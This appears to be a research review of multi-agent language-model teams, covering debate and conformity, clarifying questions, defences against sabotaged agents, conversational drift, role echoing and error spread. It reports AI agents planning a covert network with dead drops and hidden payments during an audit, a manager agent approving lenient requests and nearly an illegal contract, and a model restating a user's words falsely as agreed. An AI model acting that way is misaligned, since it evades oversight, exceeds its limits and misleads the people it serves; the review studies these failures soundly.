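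The table also shows that better individual answers need not improve a group's decision. Full debate helped the average agent more than reconsidering alone did, but the majority vote was right equally often. Debate made 107 majority answers right and another 107 wrong relative to reconsidering alone, and it used 57 per cent more tokens. An agent that switches to a correct answer most of its peers already support improves its own score without changing the vote.

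Whether an agent can be corrected depends heavily on how many of its peers give the right answer. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answers alone, 49 per cent had no peer with the right answer. In a follow-up, the researchers used the answer key to choose what four peers would say. GPT-4o was right 5.6 per cent of the time when none of the four was right and only 14 per cent when one was, but 61 per cent when two were and 89 per cent when three were.

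However, when Hao and colleagues compared GPT-4o agents that had similar numbers of peers backing their first answer, the agents were more likely to correct an error than to adopt one. Those that started wrong and had at least one correct peer switched to the right answer 33 per cent of the time after seeing the others' choices. Those that started right switched to a wrong answer 24 per cent of the time. Choi and colleagues' model assumes that agents favour neither right nor wrong answers, so it is slightly too pessimistic for GPT-4o.

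Plausible but wrong reasoning also persuades agents. In another experiment, an agent's instructions said it had already given a particular answer, which was correct, and one peer then presented a wrong answer in different ways. The researchers chose cases likely to produce errors, so only the differences between the rows and columns matter.

| What came with the peer's wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
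|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| A claim that it was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| General text that did not solve the problem | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| Plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87% | 37% | 54% |

Empty text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek less likely, but all three models were most likely to adopt it when given specific wrong reasoning. In a debate, the detail that lets an agent check a peer's answer can also make a wrong answer convincing.

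Social psychologists distinguish going along with a group to fit in from treating its members' answers as evidence. An agent can conform just because it treats the other agents' answers as evidence. If four people work separately and all disagree with someone, that person has good reason to reconsider. Disagreement from four copies of the same model is much weaker evidence because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. An agent that treats their answers as independent will defer to them too often.

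### When debate helps

The largest gains come from problems whose answers agents can check. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles in which agents work out each character's role from what the characters say. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The teams, mostly of three agents, used models such as GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-Flash.

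Their format is closer to conversation than Du and colleagues' is. Agents take turns discussing one character, and each may then revise its view of that character before the discussion moves on. Debate raised groups' success rate from 17 to 69 per cent on four-character puzzles and from 3 to 36 per cent on eight-character puzzles. The average agent's own score rose from 35 to 77 per cent on the four-character puzzles, so the group's improvement did not come only from counting votes.

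But Wu and colleagues did not report how well the same agents did when they reconsidered alone. Stav and colleagues found that models removed about two thirds of their errors on similar puzzles by reviewing their own answers. Peers may therefore account for only part of the improvement, and Wu and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether taking one character at a time caused it.

The agents' ability mattered much more than how the debate was arranged. Letting agents choose the order of discussion, showing them one another's confidence or adding a second pass had no clear effect on accuracy. The most valuable changes, which were also among the rarer ones, came when an agent in a wrong majority switched to the right answer. This requires agents that can follow a correct dissenter's argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched in 34 per cent of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30 per cent, but Gemini 2.5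 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 4 per cent.

These results give some support to the rival account, which holds that recovery depends on what agents know and can work out. They are not conclusive, because Wu and colleagues did not compare asking about a step with supplying a different answer.

Mixing models helps less reliably, even though it should make shared errors rarer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and compared each team's vote before debate with its vote after two rounds. On common-sense questions, all ten teams scored lower after debate, though some of the losses were within the margin of error. A team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 per cent on a test of general academic knowledge. Agents changed from right to wrong answers more often than the reverse, and they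 were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with them.

The team with one of each model did gain from debate on two of the three tests. Compared with the team's own vote, debate raised its score from 58 to 63 per cent on academic knowledge and from 87 to 90 per cent on school maths. But its best member, GPT-4o-mini, working alone, scored 83 and 93 per cent on those tests.

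Other comparisons gave similar results. Li and colleagues found that combining different models mostly did not improve performance. Wu and colleagues found modest gains from diversity when the group's members were strong. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. Debate then scored 84 per cent on medical questions and voting scored 82 per cent, a difference of five questions.

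None of these debates included the strongest models of late 2026. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna resisted the user when they could check the user's claims. This suggests that newer agents would give up fewer right answers in debate. They would also start with fewer wrong answers for their peers to correct.

### Reducing conformity

Telling agents to prioritise correct answers does not seem to stop them from abandoning those answers in debate. Wynn and colleagues told agents to maximise a payoff that they would receive only for correct answers. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

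Hao and colleagues tried a more selective remedy. They trained a program to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using only information available after the first round. They then gave the most susceptible fifth an instruction encouraging independent thinking. Among those agents, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful adoption fell by 2.1. Accuracy did not detectably improve.

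The instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points when the researchers used the answer key to choose which agents received it. They chose agents that had the right answer, had kept it when reconsidering alone, and seemed most at risk of giving it up. Encouraging independence therefore helps agents that are right, but it also discourages agents that are wrong from accepting corrections, and a working system usually has no answer key to tell them apart.

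Choi and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they used the answer key to stop agents from changing right answers, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds of debate rose from 50 to 68 per cent. Without the key, they used the majority as a substitute. In one version, an agent kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in another, it adopted the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Accuracy after two rounds of debate then averaged about 76 per cent over the seven tests, compared with 73 for ordinary debate and 77 for a simple vote.

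In some kinds of work, a reliable check could replace the answer key. If a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof, software can protect that result from further revision and send only the failures to other agents. For answers with no such check, a vote before any discussion takes less computation than a debate and is usually about as accurate. All these remedies control how readily an agent gives way to its peers, but none lets it ask a peer how that peer reached its answer.

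## Do agent teams fail less when members ask each other questions?

Agents often guess when asking a question would have given them the answer, so some developers have designed teams whose members ask each other questions. An early example is ChatDev (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a team of GPT-3.5 agents that writes small programs. Each agent has a job, such as programmer, reviewer or tester. Two agents carry out each step of the work together, with one giving instructions and the other following them.

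Vague instructions often led to incomplete or faulty code, so Qian and colleagues added a step called "communicative dehallucination", in which the agent following an instruction first asks for a specific detail, such as the exact name of a software library. For example, if a reviewer told a programmer that a game needs sound, the programmer would ask which library to use and which part of it plays sounds, then write the code once the reviewer had named both. Without this step, the programmer might pick a library and make up the name of a function in it. The agents deal with one such problem at a time.

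This is close to the human pattern, because the agent that has to act on an instruction asks about it and the agent that gave the instruction clarifies it. The reviewer can answer even if it had no library in mind, since it can choose one.

Qian and colleagues compared the team's programs with and without the questioning step.

| | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with no placeholders where code should be | 56% | 47% |
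| Programs that ran | 88% | 84% |
| Similarity between the code and the request (out of 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overall quality (the three combined) | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The questions mainly helped the agents fill in missing code. They made almost no difference to how well the code matched the request, although the similarity score is a crude measure of that. Removing the questions also removed the extra rounds of work, so some of the gain may have come from giving the programmer more chances to improve its code.

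### A questioner between the agents

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) began by looking for the errors that questions might prevent. Several annotators labelled each message that one agent passed to another in 824 logs of multi-agent work. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84) and sorted the errors into four types. The last column of the table comes from later tests of AgentAsk, the system Lin and colleagues built to deal with these errors.

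| Error | Share of errors | What goes wrong | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | 36.8% | The message contains a wrong fact or a malformed result | 75.4% |
| Data gap | 29.1% | The message leaves out a condition, a unit or a special case | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | 27.3% | Agents use the same name or pronoun for different things | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | 6.8% | The work goes to an agent whose role does not suit it | 49.5% |

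People repair problems like data gaps and referential drift in conversation. Signal corruption is different because a recipient can understand a false statement perfectly.

AgentAsk is a small language model that reads each message before the recipient acts on it. It decides whether to ask a question, whether to put it to the sender or the recipient, and what to ask. Lin and colleagues express its goal as

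maximise E[U(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B,

where τ is everything AgentAsk sees and does during a task, *U* measures success, *C* is the cost of the questions in text and time, and *B* is the budget. E stands for the average over many tasks.

They trained AgentAsk in two stages. First, a large model went through logged handoffs and marked where it would have asked a question, whom it would have asked and what it would have said. AgentAsk learned to copy these decisions. But copying could not teach it to weigh the benefit of a question against its cost in new situations, so the second stage used reinforcement learning. At each handoff, AgentAsk received

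- +1 if it asked a question and did not need to ask again,
- −1 if it asked a question and still needed to ask another,
- 0 if it let the message pass.

Lin and colleagues also penalised frequent questions and gave a bonus for correctly formatted ones. A further reward depended on whether the team's final answer was right, and they increased its weight as training went on.

If a question settles a problem with probability *p*, the first reward averages 2*p* − 1. At the rates in the table, the average is 0.65 for a data gap, 0.17 for referential drift and −0.01 for a capability gap. This reward therefore encourages AgentAsk to ask about missing details but gives it almost no incentive to ask whether an agent suits the job.

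### One handoff, with and without a question

Suppose a freight company charges €0.50 per kilogram for loads up to 1,000 kilograms and €0.40 per kilogram for heavier ones. One agent reads an order for a 1,200-pound load and sends the message "Weight: 1,200" to a second agent, which calculates the price.

Without a question, the second agent assumes kilograms, applies the rate for heavy loads and quotes €480. With AgentAsk, the questioner notices that the weight has no unit. It asks the first agent, which has read the order, "Is that kilograms or pounds?" The first agent answers "Pounds." The second converts the weight to 544 kilograms, applies the ordinary rate and quotes €272.

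Suppose the order gave no unit and the first agent had assumed kilograms. It would answer "Kilograms", the questioner would ask nothing more, and the quote would stay at €480. AgentAsk would still earn +1 for its question. In training, the reward for the final answer would count against this outcome, but a freight company's agents have no correct answer to check against. The rates at which questions "settled" errors have the same weakness, because they show only that AgentAsk did not need to ask again, and the reply could still be false.

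In human conversation, the person who has to respond usually points out a problem with what was said. Here an outside questioner does this, so the recipient doesn't have to notice that anything is missing. That is an advantage because agents often fail to notice, but the questioner sees only the message and its recent context. It may ask for information the recipient already has, or miss a gap that only the recipient could recognise.

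### Does it matter who asks?

Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, they also had GPT-5 ask the questions. The table shows their results averaged over the four systems.

| Test | No added questions | AgentAsk | GPT-5 as questioner | Errors that AgentAsk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 92.4% | 94.5% | 95.4% | 28% |
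| Competition maths (MATH) | 51.2% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 91.3% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 27% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 82.4% | 86.4% | 87.9% | 23% |
| Short Python tasks (MBPP) | 79.2% | 83.5% | 84.9% | 21% |

AgentAsk raised each system's average score by 3.3 to 3.5 points. It added less than 10 per cent to the cost, as Lin and colleagues say, but sometimes slowed the team by more than that, by as much as 19 per cent. Using GPT-5 as the questioner produced the paper's headline gain of up to 4.69 points, but added 18 to 44 per cent to the cost.

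The questioner's ability mattered a great deal. When GPT-4o-mini, which was no more capable than the agents, asked the questions, average scores rose by only about one point. AgentAsk itself, which used the small model Qwen-3-4B, gained half a point or less after the copying stage and made most of its gains after reinforcement learning. A version based on another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained only about half a point after both stages. Lin and colleagues present AgentAsk as easy to add to any system, but these figures suggest that its benefit depends heavily on the model it uses.

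This has at least two possible explanations. A better questioner may identify more accurately which messages need a question. It may also put some of the answer into the question. "Shouldn't the loop start at 1?" points to the mistake and suggests the correction, as a restricted offer does in conversation. AgentAsk's training could favor such questions, since Lin and colleagues rewarded it when the team got the right answer. If hints account for much of the gain, the results support the rival account, in which a checker helps because it has information the author lacks.

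Lin and colleagues also tested which rewards mattered, using one system on the Python tasks. It scored 79.0 per cent without questions and 83.6 with AgentAsk. The score fell to 80.1 when AgentAsk was trained without the reward for settling the matter, and to 79.7 when it was trained only with the reward for a right final answer. On competition maths, training with that reward alone also raised the added cost from 6 to 82 per cent. AgentAsk therefore had to learn from the immediate effect of each question to avoid asking far too many.

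The paper contains at least one apparent error. In a comparison with another training method, PPO, all 20 PPO scores are identical to the scores without a questioner. This doesn't directly affect the main results, but it is a reason for another team to repeat them.

These experiments and ChatDev's results partly support the prediction that questions help when content is missing, ambiguous or garbled, but not when agents share a false belief. Missing details were the easiest errors to resolve, and ChatDev's questions mostly filled in missing code. About 42 per cent of AgentAsk's questions about ambiguous references failed to resolve them, although these should have been easy too, since people deal with them by asking "Who?" Perhaps the agents had already used a name in two senses across several messages, so one answer fixed only part of the problem.

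The claim about shared false beliefs is still untested, because neither study compared questions with a plain instruction to reconsider. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that AgentAsk cannot fix errors that arise inside an agent, such as hallucinations, and say these errors need better models.

### Challenging a message or rewriting it

Testing the prediction that asking is safer than supplying an answer requires a different comparison. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) come closest to making one in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They sabotaged teams of agents in two ways. In some runs, they rewrote one agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes. In others, they altered that agent's messages before they reached its teammates, by default changing a fifth of the lines in each.

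They then tried two defences. The Challenger is an extra instruction for every agent to judge the messages it receives before doing its own work. The agent replies "unsafe" if it thinks a message contains deliberate errors and "safe" if not. The Inspector is a separate agent that reads every message, along with the conversation so far, and rewrites any that seem to contain deliberate errors. In the terms of conversation analysis, an agent following the Challenger instruction initiates repair when it replies "unsafe", and the Inspector makes an other-correction. The reply "unsafe" is about as specific as "Huh?" because it doesn't identify the faulty line.

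The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems solved by a team consisting of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

| | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| One agent has faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Both defences recovered most of the loss. The Inspector did better against the faulty agent and the Challenger against altered messages, but by only six or seven problems. Huang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about which defence suits which kind of sabotage.

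The first row matters most for the prediction, because a checker that rewrites good messages should lower the score when nobody has sabotaged the team. The Inspector did not lower it, and the Challenger lowered it by about three problems, which could easily be chance. These results do not support the idea that asking is safer than supplying a replacement.

They don't refute it either, because the two checkers were not equal. The Inspector had the conversation history and no other job, while each Challenger also had its own work to do. Final scores can also miss the damage from a bad rewrite, since a later agent may undo it. Both prompts warned that a "vicious" agent might be present, so these agents had much more reason to be suspicious than people do in ordinary conversation.

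An agent asked about one error in its work can end up fixing another that nobody had noticed. In one case from the study, an agent's program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, returned the wrong value for the first number. The researchers then inserted a second, more obvious error. Another agent noticed only the inserted error and asked the first agent to correct it, and the first agent fixed both.

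In another case, an agent correctly reported a bug in a short program. The researchers then showed it the same faulty line, marked as fixed in a comment, and the agent replied that the code looked good. This kind of comment misled all six multi-agent systems in the study. The agent that asks for a repair needs to check the new code as well as the reply.

How a team communicates also affects whether its members can ask for repairs. Averaged over several kinds of task, sabotage lowered scores by 23.7 points in teams where messages passed one way along a chain, 10.5 points where all agents could talk to one another, and 5.5 points in hierarchies. Agents in a one-way chain can't question the sender of a message, which may partly explain why chains did worst. But Huang and colleagues attribute the success of hierarchies to a senior agent that sees several versions of the same work, and the teams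 also differed in their roles and instructions.

Some designs discourage questions. In Camel, one of the systems in the study, one agent directs another, and the directing agent's prompt includes the sentence "You should instruct me not ask me questions." The second agent may decline instructions, but in the experiments it had trouble recognising harmful ones. In both Camel and another system, MetaGPT, sabotaging the agent in charge did more damage than sabotaging the one that did the work.

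Researchers still compare newer systems with the combination of Challenger and Inspector, as *MA-Mesh* (2026) does with its own design. The MA-Mesh software also enforces time limits and can transfer a failed agent's role, which helps when an agent has stopped running and can't answer questions.

### Peers, tests and proof checkers

Many teams combine discussion with automatic checks, which makes it hard to tell what the discussion contributes. Qian and colleagues measured ChatDev's programs after each stage, which helps separate the two. Before review, 74 per cent of the programs ran. This rose to 81 per cent after another agent reviewed the code and to 88 per cent after the agents tested it and read the error messages, so review and testing each added seven points. However, the share of programs without placeholders fell from 62.5 to 57.5 per cent during the review, so not all of the reviewer's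 suggestions were improvements.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. A lead agent divided up the work. The other 999 had instructions to check with the lead if a task was unclear, which gave them an explicit way to initiate repair.

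The agents checked their proofs with Lean, and a grader checked each one they submitted to the shared project. A helper that misunderstood its task could waste time or prove something useless, but Lean would reject any false step. The researchers had also supplied the 60 statements to prove, so the agents did not have to decide how to express the theorem. The proof is excellent evidence that large teams can do difficult mathematics, but it gives little indication of whether their questions caught errors.

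Lean could not keep the team organised, though. In Anthropic's earlier work on the same theorem, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. A shared graph fixed this by linking each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, so that any agent could see what still needed a proof. In the later experiment, the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Agents need to ask fewer questions when they can look up the answers in tools like these.

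Lean provides the final check in mathematics, but other work often relies on another agent's judgment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team of 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings on a shared forum, and a separate agent, the arbiter, decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

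With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But the team could search more widely, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the parts of the code where the separate agents had been told to look. Within those parts, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The team's total also reflects peer review and the arbiter's decisions together, so it doesn't measure how many false reports the peers caught.

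Questions between peers could have helped in an experiment from the same research, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. Every agent had the facts that favoured the wrong option, but the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents could not tell from the shared facts that anything was missing, so a general question such as "What do you know that the rest of us don't?" might have helped more than a query about a particular message.

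### When the message arrives too late

A question or correction doesn't help if the recipient acts before reading it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents that shared a food order or travel booking, with each agent working for a different person. One person in every group had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

Across four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent that completed the order or booking was sent the request in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. But the request was in its context by the time it acted in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, because the agent could complete the purchase before the software showed it a waiting message. Agents honoured the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when it was in their context, and 19 to 36 per cent of the time when it was not.

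Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with different rules. The table shows how often the new run honoured the request.

| Rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can complete the purchase | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent must read all waiting messages first | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, with notes on items and acknowledgements from their owners | 78.9% | 72.0% |

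A plain rerun fixed many of the failures, so each change should be compared with a rerun. Appointing a lead made almost no difference, but requiring agents to read their messages helped a lot. That rule gives an agent's peers a chance to object before it acts, much as the next turn in a conversation gives listeners a chance to object. Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding. If they are right, acknowledgements should help too, but the further gain from them was too uncertain to confirm this.

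Better communication does not help an agent that has the facts and fails to act on them. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, agents tried to book urgent patients into a full clinic, which required moving a routine appointment. In some versions, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient in time, the responsible agent already had every relevant fact 57 per cent of the time. Opus 5 teams also succeeded more often without direct messages (81 per cent) than with them (69.5 per cent), though they could use shared patient notes either way.

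The most helpful change was a set of instructions that included a rule to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments. It raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams that could exchange messages from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. These agents had mostly been booking patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, and they would not have learned that this was wrong by asking about the patient's condition.

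## Why do agents sometimes drift together with none of them objecting?

Listeners initiate repair in response to what someone has just said, and in human conversation nearly all repairs begin within three turns. Repair works for a message that is unclear or doesn't fit the one before it. It can miss a failure that builds slowly, because each message may be a reasonable reply to the last even when the conversation has moved far from where it began.

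Suppose two agents each reply with 10 per cent more enthusiasm than the message they received. The enthusiasm nearly doubles in seven messages, and after 30 it is 17 times its starting level. An agent that compares each message only with the previous one never sees more than a 10 per cent change. It would notice the problem much earlier if it compared each message with the first.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

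In May 2025, Anthropic described something similar in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour. Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points.

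The instances drifted together by accepting and extending each other's words. One wrote that the two had traced "a perfect arc from uncertainty to cosmic participation". The other agreed that they had "indeed traced that arc" and added that they had become living proof that consciousness transcends itself. By Clark and Brennan's standard, such replies are good evidence of understanding, since each closely fits the message before it.

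These instances had no task, so they had nothing to drift from and little reason to object. But in automated tests where Claude did have a task or role, about 13 per cent of conversations also reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, where an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning a covert network with dead drops and hidden cryptocurrency payments, and ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open."

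When the researchers let the two instances end their open-ended conversations, the instances did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage.

Newer models still drift, though to different places. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes running 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models.

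| Model | How conversations often ended | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The bliss state disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Some pairs began by inventing a small task but abandoned it within a few turns.

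The Mythos Preview instances did notice that something was wrong. In one conversation, an instance promised not to answer if another symbol came. Its partner thanked it and agreed to let that be the last word, but the next message was a turtle emoji. The researchers had set every conversation to run for 30 turns, so the instances could not end it by agreeing to stop. Agents can recognise trouble and talk about it at length without any means of fixing it.

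### The shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar escalation between agents running a business. An agent called Claudius ran small shops in Anthropic's offices, using Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and discussed strategy with Claudius in a Slack channel.

Staff sometimes found in the morning that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. In one message, Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and reported that in 12 hours and 47 minutes the business had gone from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement" and repeated the figures under the heading "ULTIMATE COMPLETION METRICS". The messages still read like business reports, so each one looked like a suitable answer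 to the last.

Anthropic had hoped that a manager, Cash, would stop Claudius giving away too much. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

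The same reason may explain why the two agents missed a legal problem. An employee asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead, and Cash had drafted terms for 400 pounds, when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan and apologised.

So the agents could act on an objection once someone raised one. But the employee also supplied a fact about the law that neither agent had brought up, so the case fits the rival account. Anthropic reports these incidents but does not say how common such incidents were.

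### Agents that take on their partner's role

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents slip into their partner's role. The researchers paired a customer's agent with a seller's agent to book a hotel room, buy a car or order industrial supplies. Each agent had its own goals, tools and private information, and saw only the messages the other sent. They ran more than 2,500 conversations, with 22 configurations of the customer's model and three of the seller's. GPT-4o then read each completed conversation and judged whether either agent had started to speak or act as the other.

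In one conversation, the seller offered a car for $35,500 and a backup camera for $500 more. The customer's agent replied, "I can include the backup camera for you", and proposed a total of $35,000. The seller's agent answered, "Perfect! That sounds like a great deal."

Unlike in the bliss conversations, the trouble here is visible in a single message. A human seller would probably have asked what the customer meant by offering to include part of the seller's own car. The seller's agent responded only to the offer and left the confusion uncorrected. The swap also cost the seller $1,000, although the customer's agent was the one that had lost track of its role.

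The rate of echoing depended heavily on the customer's model.

| Customer's model | Conversations with echoing, across the three kinds of deal |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

Reasoning made little difference. The average was 32.8 per cent for reasoning models and 37.7 per cent for the others, and more reasoning effort did not lower it. The figures depend on which model judges the conversations. In one sample, GPT-4o flagged 28 per cent, while three other models flagged between 38 and 46 per cent.

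About 93 per cent of all conversations ended in a completed deal, so a company that counted only completed deals would not have seen the problem. Some echoes also came too late to matter. After the hotel confirmed a booking, one customer's agent confirmed it back and said, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training causes this, because developers mostly train models to serve people, and a model playing a customer has to do the opposite. Echoing was rarer in conversations between a doctor and a patient. The researchers think the clear difference in authority may have helped the agents keep to their roles.

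### Errors restated as settled history

An agent can also misstate what was said earlier and present its version as already agreed. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) calls this a trace mutation. The paper is about conversations between a person and a model, so applying the term to groups of agents is an inference.

In the main example, a frustrated programmer told a model that they would return to a software framework and unify it later, but that today he needed to escape from it. The model replied, "Got it. That's the right call today", and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". The model had ruled out work that the programmer only wanted to postpone.

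Bensen argues that ordinary repair works poorly on such errors because the model does not present its version as new. Someone who notices the change has to reopen a matter that the model has treated as settled, and the agreeable opening makes the change harder to notice. Bensen is right that objecting is harder in such cases, but this misreading was visible in the next turn. The programmer could have answered, "No, I mean we'll unify it later", just as Annie told the engineer that she had meant roads. The example therefore shows how a speaker might miss an available chance for third-position repair.

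A mutation can also change who was responsible for something. When a user asked "are we really sneaking a different section into methodology?", the model answered that "you've been sneaking" the material in, although they had written the document together.

The problem may be worse for agents that work from summaries. If a summary contains the altered version, the next agent has no original to compare it with. An agent that reads "the team rejected unification" has no reason to ask a question, because the sentence is clear and complete.

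To find out whether other models would notice the error, Bensen asked models from ten families to assess the exchange about the framework. None identified the reversal without help. This is weak evidence, because the examples came from Bensen's own sessions, Bensen alone scored the answers, and the wording of the questions changed during the study. The models may also have reasonably disagreed with Bensen's reading. "No 'later we'll unify'" could mean that the plan for today would not mention later work, rather than that the work would never happen.

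### How errors grow through a team

An error that no agent questions can spread to other agents' work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how this depends on a team's structure. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and software repair, and all the systems had the same tools and token budget.

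In independent teams, each agent worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned work, checked the results and combined them. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other, and hybrid teams had both a lead and some direct contact between members.

| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Hybrid | Centralised |
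|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error amplification in the traces | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | – | 9.1% |
| Left out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | – | 8.3% |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 26.4% | 18.3% |

The figures in the first row measure trace-level amplification, which Kim and colleagues define as the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. They estimated it by analysing the tokens in each system's records. The score of 17.2 for independent teams does not mean that they failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed 53 per cent of the time. However, Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams had no coordination failures, which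 is hard to reconcile with that score.

A simpler measure divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's:

A = E(team) / E(single agent).

Kim and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates in the table imply 1.18 for independent teams and close to 1 for the rest. Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success by itself once they controlled for other features of the teams.

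The kinds of error teams made are better evidence that structure matters. Centralised teams left out established information about a third as often as independent teams, and contradicted themselves about half as often. But they completed no more tasks than a single agent, and took about 28 turns per task compared with 7, so coordination used up much of the budget available for the work. More contact did not always help. In hybrid teams, numerical errors increased and coordination failures reached 12.4 per cent.

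*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* offers a theory of why a lead agent should help. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) assumes that *n* agents make errors independently, each with probability *p*, and that a single uncaught error spoils the result. An independent team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most *n* times the failure rate of one agent. If a lead sees all the agents' work and catches a share *d* of the errors, the probability falls to

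1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If four agents work independently and each errs 10 per cent of the time, the team fails 34 per cent of the time. A lead that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to just under 10 per cent, about the same as one agent working alone.

The theory also implies that a team of four cannot multiply failures by more than four. The teams in the main experiments had at most four agents, so their score of 17.2 must measure something else.

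The benefit depends on *d*, which may be low for errors that the lead would make itself. Seymour Cash could see the onion contract and had the authority to stop it, but did not recognise the problem.

### Does missed trouble come to light later?

The fifth prediction from conversation analysis was that agents seldom notice trouble later if they miss it in the next few turns. The echoing conversations fit this prediction but hardly test it, because echoing began at turn 7.6 on average and conversations often ended before turn 10, which left partners little time to object. Shekkizhar and colleagues also do not report how often a partner objected.

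Bensen cites experiments by Laban and colleagues in which users revealed a task over several turns. Models that made a wrong assumption typically failed to recover from it. However, each conversation involved only one model, so the experiments don't show whether a second agent would have noticed the mistake.

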